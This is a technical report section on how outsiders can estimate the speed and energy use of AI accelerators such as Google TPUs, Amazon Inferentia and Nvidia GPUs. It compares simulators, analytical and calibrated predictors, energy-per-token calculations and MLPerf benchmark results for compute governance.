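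SCALE-Sim simulates systolic arrays such as those in TPUs, including the time data take to cross the array, which a roofline omits. According to SemiAnalysis, each matrix unit in the TPU v5e is a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers. If the grid holds a block of weights while rows of data flow through it, the last result for a single row emerges after about 255 cycles, because the data have to cross the grid in both directions. At peak speed, the multiplications for that row would take one cycle, so utilisation is about 0.4%. With 1,000 rows, the process takes about 1,254 cycles and utilisation rises to about 80%.

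These figures assume that the grid finishes one block of weights before it starts the next. A real chip may overlap consecutive blocks, so a simulator's inputs must include whether it does, how quickly new weights arrive, and how much data the on-chip memory can hold in the meantime.

Companies rarely publish such details. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Prediction for LLM Inference on NPU Systems*, checked what Google had disclosed about the TPU v4, v5e and v6e, and Amazon about Inferentia2. Both companies gave the size and number of the matrix units for every chip. Only Amazon described the on-chip memory in enough detail for a simulator. Neither company published detailed HBM timing or how data travel across the chip's internal network.

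An outsider can work out some of the missing values. For example, Google does not give the clock speed of the v5e, but the chip has four matrix units with 16,384 multipliers each, and each multiplier performs two operations per cycle. To reach 197 TFLOP/s, the chip must run at about 1.5 gigahertz. This kind of calculation does not give the memory timings or the routes across the chip.

Park and colleagues tested how much undisclosed chip details matter using PyTorchSim, which simulates PyTorch models cycle by cycle on a virtual chip. Its mean error had previously been 11.5% for Google's TPU v3. For Inferentia2, they estimated the undisclosed details. The error was 7.6% for matrix multiplication, but 232% to 323% for operations that work on one element at a time or add up many elements.

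A predicted time can't be more than 100% too low, so the larger errors must be overestimates. Their effect on the total depends on how much of the running time these operations take. If the operations took a tenth of it, overestimating their time by 250% would add 25% to the predicted total. So a good result for matrix multiplication isn't enough to show that a simulator can predict the speed of a whole model.

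### Counting the work in a language model

Another group of predictors starts from the language model and describes the chip in less detail. These programs take the model's dimensions, the number format, the lengths of the prompt and answer, and the number of users, then count the operations and bytes in each layer.

*Forecasting LLM Inference Performance via Hardware-Agnostic Analytical Modeling* (Patwari, Sirasao and Das, 2025) presents LIFE, a method developed at the chip company AMD for converting these counts into time. For prefill, LIFE multiplies the chip's peak throughput and memory bandwidth by an efficiency factor, then divides each operation's arithmetic by the adjusted throughput and its memory traffic by the adjusted bandwidth. It adds up the arithmetic times and the memory times separately, includes a small delay for starting each operation, and takes the larger total. Decode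 time depends almost entirely on the memory time.

The result depends heavily on the efficiencies, which the user has to measure or assume. Processing a prompt of 2,048 tokens with the Llama2-7B model takes 29.3 trillion operations. Nvidia's V100 GPU, which peaks at 126 trillion operations per second, would need 0.23 seconds at full efficiency. The AMD team measured 0.4 seconds, so the efficiency was 59%.

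Other hardware gave very different results. In prefill, a laptop processor reached 78% of its peak with a 64-token prompt and 48% with a 2,048-token one. The AI accelerator in another AMD laptop chip reached 11% with 128 tokens and 24% with 1,536. In decode, the laptop processor used as little as 3% of its memory bandwidth, while the V100 used 51 to 60%. An outsider could not have predicted these percentages from the peak figures alone.

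Patwari and colleagues report that LIFE's forecasts closely matched their measurements, but the match was close only where the assumed efficiency was near the real one. With an assumed efficiency of 50%, the forecasts for decode on the V100 were 17 to 19% too low. With the same assumption, LIFE forecast 0.07 seconds for the 128-token prompt on the laptop accelerator, but the measured time was 0.3 seconds. For decode on the laptop processor, the team assumed 10% efficiency, and the forecast speed with a 2,048-token prompt was 3.6 times the measured speed.

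GenZ, another analytical model, can apply a single efficiency to the whole system. This makes it easy to use, but efficiency also changes with the task. Patwari and colleagues found that one type of matrix multiplication in the attention layers, which relate each token to the others, grows from 1% of the arithmetic for a 256-token prompt to 72% for a 65,536-token prompt. A chip that handles this operation poorly will be much less efficient with long prompts than short ones.

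*RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single efficiency figure with a model of how a GPU divides up each matrix multiplication. It tries many ways to cut the matrices into tiles, discards those that need more on-chip memory or other resources than the GPU has, and uses the fastest of the rest. It then simulates traffic between GPUs, including the queues that form when several messages need the same link. The user has to supply details of the GPU's caches and processing units as well as the layout of the network.

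The team compared RAPID-LLM's predictions with published measurements of Nvidia GPUs in 124 cases and found a mean error of 10.0%. For inference, the error was 9.8% on the A100 and 5.4% on the H100 over 28 cases. GenZ's errors on the same inference tests were 38.9% on the A100 and 25.3% on the H100.

RAPID-LLM's results for training are more relevant to compute governance, because regulators mainly want to know how many operations a training run used. On clusters of 64 to 3,072 A100s, its predictions of training time had a mean error of 9.9%. The mean error was 13.2% over 52 H100 set-ups that split all of the model's weights across the GPUs. For mixture-of-experts models on 64 to 1,024 H100s, RAPID-LLM predicted MFU directly, with a mean error of 6.7% over 11 set-ups. An error in MFU causes an equal percentage error in an estimate of total operations.

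RAPID-LLM needs no detailed timings of the target chip, but its developers did fit its constants for compute, memory and network utilisation to measurements from 31 of the 124 cases. Errors on similar held-back cases were within two percentage points of those on the cases used for fitting, so the constants were not just tailored to those 31 cases.

The compute constant was 100% for the A100 and 85% for the H100. The team attributes the difference to effects such as the H100 slowing down when it gets hot. Someone with only A100 measurements who used 100% for the H100 would have underestimated the time for arithmetic by 15%. These two GPUs are much more alike than a GPU and a custom accelerator.

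Software also limits the accuracy of analytical models. Karfakis and colleagues note that an update to Nvidia's inference software changed the measured throughput of an H100 by up to 11% in one setting. A model based only on hardware would give the same prediction before and after the update.

### Fitting a predictor to measurements

Developers can avoid modelling some of the chip's details by timing it. Vidur, a simulator for GPU systems that serve language models, uses timings of each operation on the target GPU at many sizes. It estimates the times for sizes in between with a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees. Vidur then simulates how requests arrive, queue and are grouped into batches. It needs new timings for each combination of model and GPU.

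Two studies found very different errors for Vidur. Karfakis and colleagues used Vidur's bundled A100 timings and found a mean error of 24.7% in total response time across the 20 cases those timings covered. In *KernelSight-LM*, Yao, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Vidur on Nvidia's newer GB200 and found a median error of 436% in the time per output token, meaning the typical prediction was more than five times the real value.

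The studies used different GPUs and measured different things, but Yao and colleagues attribute the 436% more specifically to Vidur's timings, which came from a different GPU mode than the one used by vLLM, the serving software in the test. In vLLM, the GPU can record a sequence of small operations and launch them together, which avoids a delay before each one. In every case, Vidur predicted that each decode step would take several times as long as it did. Calibration can therefore fail if the software used for timing does not match the software in real use.

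LENS, Park and colleagues' method for custom accelerators, predicts speed without timing individual operations. The software for these chips usually compiles a model in advance for a few fixed input lengths, called buckets, and pads each input to the next bucket length. Inputs in the same bucket therefore run the same program and take nearly the same time. When Park and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on TPU v6e chips, exceeding the 4,096-token bucket by one token raised the prefill time from 71 to 171 milliseconds. A predictor that fitted a smooth curve to a few measurements would have missed this jump.

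LENS needs two timed runs for each bucket, with answers of different lengths. Suppose that with a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the chip takes 1.2 seconds to produce 100 tokens and 3.2 seconds to produce 300. The extra 200 tokens took 2 seconds, so decode takes 10 milliseconds per token and prefill takes the remaining 0.2 seconds of each run.

LENS can then predict the time for other requests by adding up the time they spend in each bucket. A request with a 900-token prompt and a 400-token answer starts in the 1,024 bucket and moves to the 2,048 bucket after 124 tokens of the answer. If decode in the larger bucket takes 12 milliseconds per token, the total is 0.2 + 124 × 0.010 + 276 × 0.012, or about 4.75 seconds.

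Park and colleagues tested LENS in 248 cases on Inferentia2 and the TPU v4, v5e and v6e, using three models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The mean error was 2.15%, and about 90% of the predictions were within 5%. The largest error, 11.5%, was on the TPU v5e. These are the strongest results for custom accelerators among the predictors covered here, but the tests did not include training, requests whose prompt and answer together exceed 8,192 tokens, or the queues that form in a busy service.

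LENS was less accurate when the team switched the TPUs to vLLM to compare LENS with other tools. Its mean error was 5.3%, compared with 33% for MaverIQ, which was designed for GPUs. LLMServingSim 2.0, which adds up the times of individual operations and then applies a correction, had errors of more than 200% in its worst cases.

Methods that add up separate timings work poorly on these chips because different parts of the chip can work at the same time. A TPU or Inferentia chip has separate units for matrix multiplication and for simpler operations, and its compiler is designed to keep them all busy. In one experiment, a simple operation that followed a matrix multiplication added almost nothing to the total time. Park and colleagues applied a GPU method that adds up the times of the smallest units of work, and it overestimated the total time by 81 to 493%. A method based on larger groups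 of operations underestimated it by 57 to 64%, so no single correction would fix both.

The compiler also makes it hard to guess the best settings. On a GPU, a larger batch of user requests normally increases throughput until the GPU is fully occupied. On TPU v6e chips running a 7-billion-weight model, throughput was highest with a batch of 16 for some types of text and 8 for others. An outsider who assumed the operator used the largest batch that fits in memory could get the throughput wrong even with accurate hardware figures.

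KernelSight-LM combines a roofline with measurements of kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU. For each kernel, it calculates

time = roofline time × efficiency factor

with a minimum for the time the GPU needs to start a kernel. A factor of 1 means that the kernel runs at the roofline limit, and a factor of 3 means that it takes three times as long. KernelSight-LM adds up the kernel times and includes communication between GPUs and delays in the host computer. It then uses an extended version of Vidur's simulator to follow requests through the system.

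Yao and colleagues tested KernelSight-LM on the GB200 with and without measurements from that GPU. Without them, the program learned its efficiency factors from three older kinds of Nvidia GPU and took the rest from the GB200's data sheet, and its mean error per kernel was 12.1%. Adding measurements of the GB200's kernels reduced the error to 3.8%.

The difference was smaller for complete requests. Across six model families, adding measurements from the GB200 and a short serving test cut the median error in predicted time per output token from 12.8% to 6.2%. The median error in predicted time to the first token fell only from 15.4% to 14.3%, and some predictions for long prompts were off by more than 140% with or without this data.

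The median error in predicted throughput was 3.0% without GB200 measurements and 2.7% with them. These errors are less impressive than they seem, because a lightly loaded system produces tokens about as fast as requests arrive, which makes its throughput easy to predict. The error at full load, about 8%, is more useful to an outsider who wants to know a chip's maximum capacity.

LLMulator, by Chang and colleagues, is designed for dataflow accelerators, in which data pass from one processing unit to the next with little central control. It uses a pretrained language model to predict clock cycles and physical properties such as power from a description of the hardware, the program's code and the input data. The mean error on custom chip designs was 12.2%. The tool is meant for engineers early in the design process, who have all of this information. An outsider assessing a finished commercial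 chip usually has neither the detailed hardware description nor the operator's code.

A fitted predictor can fail outside the range of its training data. Chang and colleagues describe a conventional predictor trained on images up to 256 pixels in each dimension. It had an error of 10.0%, which rose to 60.2% at 1,024 pixels. The same problem could arise in a governance estimate for a new chip or an unusually large cluster.

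### Tests by rival developers

Most of these error figures come from developers comparing their own tool with others. They know their own tool better and choose the test cases, so the figures may overstate the rival tools' errors.

RAPID-LLM's tests show how much a program's set-up can affect its measured error. Karfakis and colleagues also ran a program called llm-analysis on the A100 training cases, and its error was 68.2%. They found that it was allowing time for a type of communication that these training runs did not use, and correcting for this reduced the error to 15.8%. Another program, LLMCompass, had an error of 97.9% on the A100 inference cases because it did not support a feature of the Llama 3 models, so that figure is a poor measure of its accuracy on models it does support.

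The comparison with GenZ was fairer in one respect, because Karfakis and colleagues used the efficiencies that GenZ's developers had reported for each GPU. But they used a single value for each GPU, such as 40% for the A100, and left all other settings at their defaults, so the figures of 38.9% and 25.3% describe GenZ as a new user might run it.

The ranking of tools can also depend on how error is measured. On individual GB200 kernels, Yao and colleagues report a mean error of 3.8% for KernelSight-LM with GB200 measurements and 27.7% for AIConfigurator. But for the time per output token in real requests, AIConfigurator was slightly better, with a median error of 5% against 6%. AIConfigurator's developers had measured the large operations that take up most of the time and used rough formulas for the small ones. Averaging the error over types of kernel gives the small operations far more weight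 than they have in practice.

### Calibrated and zero-shot predictions

A regulator judging an error figure most needs to know what the predictor's developers already knew about the chip. A calibrated predictor uses measurements from the chip whose speed it predicts, while a zero-shot predictor uses none. The table lists the main results by the measurements available.

| Predictor | Chip predicted | Measurements from that chip | Reported error |
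|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | Inferentia2, TPU v4, v5e and v6e | Two timed runs per bucket | 2.15% mean |
| KernelSight-LM, calibrated | Nvidia GB200 | Kernel timings and a short serving test | 3.8% mean per kernel; 6.2% median per output token |
| RAPID-LLM | Nvidia H100 and A100 | Fitted utilisation constants | 5.4% and 9.8% mean for inference |
| GenZ | Nvidia H100 and A100 | One efficiency per set-up | 25.3% and 38.9% mean for inference |
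| Vidur | Nvidia A100 | Timings of individual operations | 24.7% mean |
| Vidur | Nvidia GB200 | Timings from a different software mode | 436% median per output token |
| KernelSight-LM, zero-shot | Nvidia GB200 | None | 12.1% mean per kernel; 12.8% median per output token |
| PyTorchSim | Inferentia2 | None; some design details estimated | 7.6% for matrix multiplication; 232–323% for some other operations |

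Park and colleagues, who worked at a university in Seoul, measured LENS's error of 2.15% on chips they could use through Google's and Amazon's cloud services. For each model and batch size, LENS needed 14 timed runs, two for each of seven buckets. The measurements for the comparison with rival tools took 18 minutes, including 10 minutes of compiling.

Park and colleagues state that predictions from LENS apply only to the chip on which the user made the measurements. Taking those measurements is a modest requirement for anyone who can rent the chip, but an outsider who cannot run anything on Meta's MTIA, for example, cannot use LENS to predict its speed. The 248 cases show that LENS can predict new requests on four chips that had already been measured, but provide no evidence that it can do so on an unmeasured chip.

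KernelSight-LM's zero-shot result is the best evidence here that a data sheet can be enough, and an error of about 12% would be acceptable for many purposes. But the result comes from a single target chip, the GB200, which closely resembles the three older GPUs. All four come from Nvidia, have the same basic structure and run much of the same software. Yao and colleagues also used host-computer delays from the chip most similar to the GB200.

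Some efficiency factors were hard to transfer even between Nvidia GPUs. Large matrix multiplications took about 1.3 times their roofline time on average, and this factor varied little between GPUs. Attention took 3 to 3.5 times its roofline time, and the factor differed by up to 3.8 times between GPUs. Yao and colleagues conclude that each new GPU design needs at least one measurement of attention under realistic conditions.

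This suggests that zero-shot predictions should be more reliable for training than for long conversations, because large matrix multiplications make up more of the work in training. None of these studies has tested this with a complete training run on a custom accelerator. The PyTorchSim test on Inferentia2 comes closest, but it covered only individual operations.

An outsider can still use the roofline to set an upper limit on speed if the specifications and workload assumptions are right. Measurements of a chip's predecessors might help give a realistic estimate when nobody outside the company can test the chip itself. Google has rented out several generations of TPU, so researchers could fit a predictor to measurements of the v4, v5e and v6e, leaving out Ironwood, and then test its predictions on Ironwood. Park and colleagues leave open whether the timings of such chips follow a consistent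 pattern from one design to the next.

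## Predicting energy use from a chip's design

The counts of operations and bytes that help predict a chip's speed can also help predict its energy use. Engineers estimate the energy of each small action inside the chip, multiply it by the number of times the chip performs that action, and add the power the chip draws whether or not it is working:

energy = sum over all actions of (count × energy per action) + static power × time

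An action might be multiplying two numbers, reading a value from on-chip memory or fetching a bit from HBM. Static power comes mostly from leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are idle. This component method needs much more information than a roofline, and the chip's designer usually keeps it private.

### Counts and energies

The counts come from a simulator or analytical model such as Timeloop, and they depend on the mapping. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices always takes a billion multiply-adds. The chip would make 2 billion reads from HBM if it fetched both inputs for each multiply-add, but only 2 million if it kept every value on the chip after the first read.

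Timeloop's users often get the energies from a companion program, which Wu, Emer and Sze describe in *Accelergy*. The user lists the chip's components, and plug-ins supply the energy of each action. One plug-in is a table of circuit data for a 40-nanometre manufacturing process. Another is CACTI, an older program that models on-chip memories. Designers can also get the energies by simulating a small circuit in detail or measuring a finished chip. Accelergy saves the energies in a table, so the user can test new workloads without calculating them again.

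The energy an action uses also depends on the data. A circuit uses most of its dynamic energy when its wires switch between 0 and 1, so repeating the same value uses less energy than changing it. Wu and colleagues found that the energy used to read from one small memory could vary by a factor of two. Some chips also skip multiplications by zero, so predicting their energy use requires knowing how many zeros the data contain.

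### Energy per token

Take again the model with 8 billion 8-bit weights, running for a single user. For each token, the chip reads 8 gigabytes, or 64 billion bits, and performs 8 billion multiply-adds. Suppose each bit costs 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and each multiply-add costs 0.3:

memory: 64 billion × 4 pJ ≈ 0.26 joules per token

arithmetic: 8 billion × 0.3 pJ ≈ 0.002 joules per token

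Reading the weights takes about 100 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

The figure of 4 picojoules per bit is close to the values chip researchers use. *Any-Rate* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, uses 3.7 picojoules per bit, and *RPU* (2026), a proposal for an inference chip, cites 3.44 for HBM3E, a recent type of HBM. Using 3.7 picojoules per bit, *Any-Rate* estimates about 0.12 joules per token for a model with 7 billion 4-bit weights. This is close to the 0.123 joules reported for another accelerator, but that result also relies on modelled memory energy, so neither figure confirms the other.

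Other figures are higher. *LLMET* (2026), a study of new memory designs, uses 5.74 picojoules per bit for HBM3E, including the energy of sending data to the processor. In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran a read-heavy test on three Nvidia H200 GPUs. The GPUs' sensors reported an average memory power of 248 watts while the memory delivered 4.52 terabytes per second, or 6.9 picojoules per bit, including the power used to stay on and refresh its contents. Depending on the figure chosen, reading the weights takes 0.22 to 0.44 joules per token.

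The 0.3 picojoules for arithmetic is a rough assumption. In *Architectures for the AI Era*, a talk on Google's TPUs, Jouppi (2025) gives 0.03 picojoules for an 8-bit addition on an old 45-nanometre process, and a multiplication uses several times more. If Ironwood draws 1 kilowatt at the FP8 peak in its specifications, it uses 0.43 picojoules per multiply-add in total, including memory and leakage, so the arithmetic alone must use less. *Any-Rate* assumes an efficiency equivalent to only about 0.02 picojoules, taken from a research chip. With any of these values, arithmetic is a tiny part of the total energy for a single user.

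The example omits the KV cache, on-chip memory, control logic, the host computer and links between chips. According to Jouppi, control logic and on-chip data storage use most of the energy of matrix multiplication in ordinary processors. A TPU's systolic array reuses each fetched value more than 100 times, which cuts this overhead per calculation by more than a factor of ten.

Static power may be the largest omission. *ReGate* (Xue and Huang, 2025) simulated chips based on several generations of TPU and found that static power accounted for 30 to 72% of the energy a busy chip used. If the other omitted items were negligible, including static power at those shares would raise the estimate from 0.26 joules per token to between 0.37 and 0.92.

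Energy per token depends as much on the number of users as on the unit energies. When 16 users share the chip, each with half a gigabyte of KV cache, the chip reads 16 gigabytes of weights and cache to produce 16 tokens. At 4 picojoules per bit, memory energy falls to about 0.03 joules per token, an eighth of the single-user figure, while arithmetic energy per token stays the same. In prefill, one read of the weights can serve a prompt of 1,000 tokens, so reading the weights takes less energy than the arithmetic. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which applies a similar calculation to GPUs, therefore reports separate energies for input and output tokens. An average over both would change with the lengths of the prompt and the answer.

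### Early tests of the method

Wu and colleagues tested Accelergy on Eyeriss, an academic chip with 168 small processing units. They compared its estimates with a detailed simulation of the finished circuit layout, which they treated as the true value. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network, the estimated total energy was within 5% of the simulated total.

This was a favourable test because the team had the complete design and took each small component's energy from the same kind of layout simulation. The result shows that adding up the components works when their energies are known.

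In the same study, models that omitted details were less accurate. The processing units used 94% of the chip's energy, and Accelergy accounted for 95% of their consumption. A method that used a single energy per access for all memories of the same level accounted for only 78%. A third method, based on a program called Aladdin, reached 88%, partly because its errors cancelled out. It left out most of the control logic but overestimated the energy used by arithmetic and local memory because it did not allow for skipped zeros.

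*NeuroMeter* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that needs less circuit data. The user enters the chip's main features, such as the size of its matrix units, its memory capacity, clock speed and voltage. The program then works out many of the smaller parts and estimates their power and area. The team, which included three Google employees, compared the results with published figures for two TPUs and Eyeriss.

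| Chip | NeuroMeter estimate | Published figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v1 | 70.86 W | 75 W (TDP) | −6% |
| TPU v2 | 255 W | 280 W (TDP) | −9% |
| Eyeriss, first AlexNet layer | 356 mW | 320 mW (running power) | +11% |
| Eyeriss, fifth AlexNet layer | 197 mW | 227 mW (running power) | −13% |

The TPU results are weak evidence of how much energy the chips use on real work, because the published figures are TDPs. The Eyeriss comparison covers real work, but Tang and colleagues took the chip's activity from published data instead of predicting it. The errors for individual components are also larger than the errors in the totals. For the fifth layer, NeuroMeter estimated that the multipliers used 23 milliwatts instead of 13 and the local memories 99 instead of 142. The team suggests that these errors arose because it knew too little about how Eyeriss skips zeros and stops the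 clock in idle circuits.

*AutoDNNchip* (2020) tested energy predictions on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for devices outside data centres. Across 15 neural networks, the average error was 6.05% and the largest was 9.17%. These are good results for a finished custom chip, but the Edge TPU is far simpler than a TPU with HBM and links to thousands of other TPUs.

### Predictors from 2025 and 2026

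ReGate includes the most relevant recent simulator for predicting the energy use of custom data-centre chips. Xue and Huang built it to study how much energy a TPU could save by switching off idle parts. It models each operation through the matrix units, memory and links. It estimates the area of each component, then derives static and dynamic power from the area, clock speed and manufacturing process.

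The team compared the simulator's timings with measurements on up to 32 real TPU v4 chips, and the two correlated closely. The check on power was weaker. For the TPU v2 and v3, which Google first deployed in 2017 and 2018, estimated idle power was within 9% and 10% of published values, and estimated TDP within 5% and 4%. Xue and Huang report no power check for the later chips they simulated, including the TPU v5p and a projected chip with almost the same memory size and bandwidth as Ironwood.

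They also had to infer some inputs, including the v5p's manufacturing process, number of matrix units and amount of on-chip memory. They used the older TPU v4i to calculate how much area their power-saving circuits would add, because no floor plan of a newer TPU was public. Their estimate of static power's share therefore extends well beyond the two chips whose power they could check. Control logic, host connections and other peripheral parts accounted for between 39 and 46% of the static energy.

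Memory is easier to test, because HBM is a standard product that also appears in GPUs and other boards. Olgun and colleagues measured 36 chips of an older type, HBM2, and built a power model from the results. Its mean error on those chips was 7.6 to 8.1%, while existing models had errors of 20 to 42%. The data alone also affected power, which was 29% higher when the values on one set of internal wires switched constantly than when they stayed the same.

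The team also tested the model on the newer HBM3E in the H200, which was harder because no public current measurements existed for it. They extrapolated from HBM2 and came within 2.4 to 5.3% of the measured power during heavy reading, depending on the assumed voltage, which Nvidia does not disclose. For idle memory, the error was 12 to 20%.

These results could help estimate the energy use of custom accelerators that use the same kind of memory. If Ironwood's HBM used 6.9 picojoules per bit, reading at the full 7,380 gigabytes per second would take about 400 watts. That is a large part of the chip's estimated 1 kilowatt, and an outsider can calculate it without knowing anything about the processor's design.

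Predictors for GPUs can be more accurate because their developers can measure the whole system. *DualScale* (2026), which adjusts GPU clock speeds to save energy, predicted energy use over 10-second periods with a mean error of 4.1% for prefill and 1.0% for decode. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* starts with the energy of each part but adds correction factors fitted to published measurements, including one that raises the memory energy to allow for inefficient access. *EnergAIzer* (2026) uses a simple performance model to estimate how busy each part of a GPU is, then converts this activity into power, so errors in the predicted activity can carry over to the predicted power.

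Much less work of this kind covers custom accelerators. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025), a study of the energy used in AI training, uses the H100 as its representative chip because of the H100's market share.

Designers of small chips can check their predictions more easily. *Machine learning-based accelerator modeling for rapid, hardware-aware neural architecture search* (Azarkhish and Emery, 2025), from the Swiss research centre CSEM, describes a predictor trained on more than 3,000 detailed simulations of single neural-network layers. It chains three random forests to predict memory bandwidth, then operations per second, then running time. The team converts these predictions into power estimates using data from circuit simulations and measurements of real chips.

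The power estimates were within about 5% of reference data for a chip called Fibonacci, and each prediction took seconds instead of hours. But the study covered only two types of layer. The training simulations also require the complete circuit description, so an outsider could not repeat the process for Trainium or MTIA.

### The TDP shortcut

Outsiders usually replace the list of components with a single power figure:

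energy = TDP × assumed load × time

Load here means average power as a share of TDP, which is different from utilisation. A chip decoding for a single user may reach less than 1% of its peak throughput and still draw substantial power, because its memory is busy and its idle circuits leak current. An analyst who used utilisation as the load would greatly underestimate the chip's energy use.

*Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, bases its energy estimates on a table of TDPs, which it attributes to vendor specifications. The table lists 230 watts for the TPU v5e, 350 for the TPU v6, 300 for Trainium2 and 23,000 for a Cerebras wafer. Google's specifications for its latest TPUs omit power, so an analyst has to estimate the TDP as well as the load.

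The TDP shortcut and the component method can give very different estimates. The roofline limits a TPU v5e to about 102 tokens per second when running the 8-billion-weight model for a single user. At 230 watts, that is 2.3 joules per token, or 1.4 joules with an assumed load of 60%. The component calculation gave 0.26 joules for memory and arithmetic, or only 27 watts at that speed. Adding static power at the highest share in ReGate's simulations raises it to 0.92 joules, well below either TDP estimate. The real figure probably lies between the component sum, which leaves out parts of the chip, and the full-load figure, which assumes that the chip runs at its thermal limit throughout. Both TDP estimates rise if the chip runs below the roofline speed.

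For a long training run, the shortcut is more dependable because the chips stay busy. In the earlier example of 10,000 Ironwood chips, assuming a load of 70% would reduce the estimate from 7.2 gigawatt-hours to 5.0. The analyst still needs measurements from similar chips to choose the load, but a reliable TDP provides a rough upper limit.

A component model could replace the assumed load with a calculation, but an outsider rarely has the inputs. Without the floor plan, an outsider would find it hard to know how far data travel across the chip, and longer wires take more energy. The voltage matters even more because dynamic energy rises with its square, so an analyst who assumed a voltage 10% too low would underestimate dynamic energy by 19%. The designer's compiler chooses the mapping, which determines how often the chip fetches the same data again.

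An outsider might still use a program like NeuroMeter to estimate a missing TDP. Its estimates for the first two TPUs were within 10%, but they relied on details Google had published about those chips, and about 21% of each chip's area was still unknown components. For Ironwood, the user would have to guess more of the design.

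## Measuring speed and power on real chips

Anyone with a chip, software that runs on it and a power meter can measure its speed and energy use without knowing the details of its circuits. Most public measurements of custom accelerators come either from benchmarks, in which companies or analysts run the same test on many systems, or from researchers with access to a few machines. Both sources cover far fewer custom chips than GPUs and provide better data on speed than on power.

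### What a benchmark has to fix

Speeds are comparable only if the chips did the same work under the same conditions. A benchmark therefore fixes the model and the accuracy it must reach. Inference benchmarks usually also limit response time. A benchmark that covers energy has to state which equipment is included in the power measurement.

The accuracy requirement stops companies from gaining speed by making results less accurate, for example by storing numbers in too few bits. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* defines its training test as how fast a system can train a model to a target quality, so processing data quickly doesn't improve a chip's result if the model learns little from it.

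The limit on waiting matters because a chip that serves more users at once produces more tokens in total but delivers them to each user more slowly. In the earlier roofline example, a TPU v5e with 16 users produced about 800 tokens per second, or 51 for each user. If a benchmark required 60 tokens per second for each user, the chip could serve only 11 users, and the total would fall to about 670.

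Energy figures depend just as much on which hardware the meter covers. Suppose a chip produces 3,000 tokens per second at 1,000 watts, and its share of the server's processors, network equipment and fans draws another 500 watts. The measured energy is 0.33 joules per token if the meter covers only the chip and 0.5 if it covers the whole server.

### MLPerf

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs MLPerf, the best-known benchmark for AI hardware, with separate suites for training and inference. Companies test their own systems and submit the results for peer review. In the Closed division, everyone uses the same reference model. The Available category covers only hardware that customers can buy or rent, according to a press release by CoreWeave, a cloud company, about its own results. Preview results cover working systems that are not yet generally available, according to electrikman.ru's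 *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026).

The latest training round, v6.1 in November 2026, includes Google's Ironwood. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* lists it alongside GPUs from Nvidia and AMD and names no other custom accelerator. One test trains DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, only partway, so the largest systems finish in under two minutes. The times below come from Hardwareluxx, CoreWeave and Google. Chip-minutes are the number of chips multiplied by the time in minutes.

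| System | Chips | Minutes to target | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 256 | 16.12 | 4,100 |
| Nvidia Rubin (CoreWeave) | 256 | 17.65 | 4,500 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,200 |
| Nvidia GB300 (Google Cloud) | 256 | 31.96 | 8,200 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 8,192 | 1.53 | 12,500 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,100 |
| Google Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,900 |

In training runs with 8,192 chips each, Ironwood took 11% longer than the GB300. This result is the best public evidence that Ironwood's high rating translates into real training speed. CoreWeave's Rubin system took 9% longer than another system with the same number of Rubin GPUs, so the gap between Ironwood and the GB300 may come as much from how the systems were set up as from the chips.

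A second test, which trains a model to write code by reinforcement learning, was less favourable to Google. A system of 640 Ironwood chips took 18.02 minutes, while CoreWeave needed 22.78 minutes with 256 of Nvidia's older GB200 GPUs. Ironwood therefore used about twice as many chip-minutes. But Hardwareluxx found that this test speeds up much less than DeepSeek-V3 as chips are added, so comparing chip-minutes penalises the larger system. Google's model also scored 0.765 at the end, above the target of 0.69, so some of the training may have been unnecessary.

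Google does not enter every round. xpu.pub's *Nvidia and Google Train to Win* (2024) reported that Trillium, Google's previous-generation chip, first appeared in the training results in November 2024. Google is not among the 20 organisations that MLCommons (2025) listed a year later.

Published accounts of the latest MLPerf Inference results mention no custom data-centre accelerators. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* and HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) both name only Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware in the September 2026 round. Google entered the TPU v5e in 2023 and Trillium in 2024 and April 2025. It skipped the next two rounds, according to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. The reports on the latest training and inference rounds also mention no chips from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Huawei or Cambricon.

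MLPerf Power adds energy measurements to these tests. For servers, the submitter puts a separate meter on the electricity supply and records the power of the whole system while the benchmark runs. Companies can submit speed alone. The September 2023 inference round had over 12,000 performance results and 5,000 power results, according to AIwire's *MLPerf Releases Latest Inference Results and New Storage Benchmark* (2023). The power results mostly describe conventional processors and GPUs, because MLPerf Power offers only limited support for specialised accelerators.

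Without a power measurement, readers have to rely on power ratings. Hardwareluxx reports Nvidia's claim that the VR200 is 2.5 to 3.7 times as fast as the GB300 in inference, and lists the VR200 at 2,300 watts and the GB300 at 1,400. If both chips ran at those figures, the VR200 would be only 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast per watt. The speedup also depends on the test, and HardverFokusz.hu reports that the VR200 was just 95% faster in one comparison.

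### InferenceX and AA-AgentPerf

Independent analysts have begun to test inference on chips whose makers stay out of MLPerf. In 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis launched the benchmark InferenceMAX, now called InferenceX, and promised to add Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. In August 2026, its *AI Chips for LLM Inference* still had pages only for Nvidia and AMD chips. By late November, its *About InferenceX* also listed Google's Ironwood TPU and OpenAI's Jalapeño, but not Trainium. That list may be incomplete, because Xie and colleagues had already reported that Trainium3 was on InferenceX.

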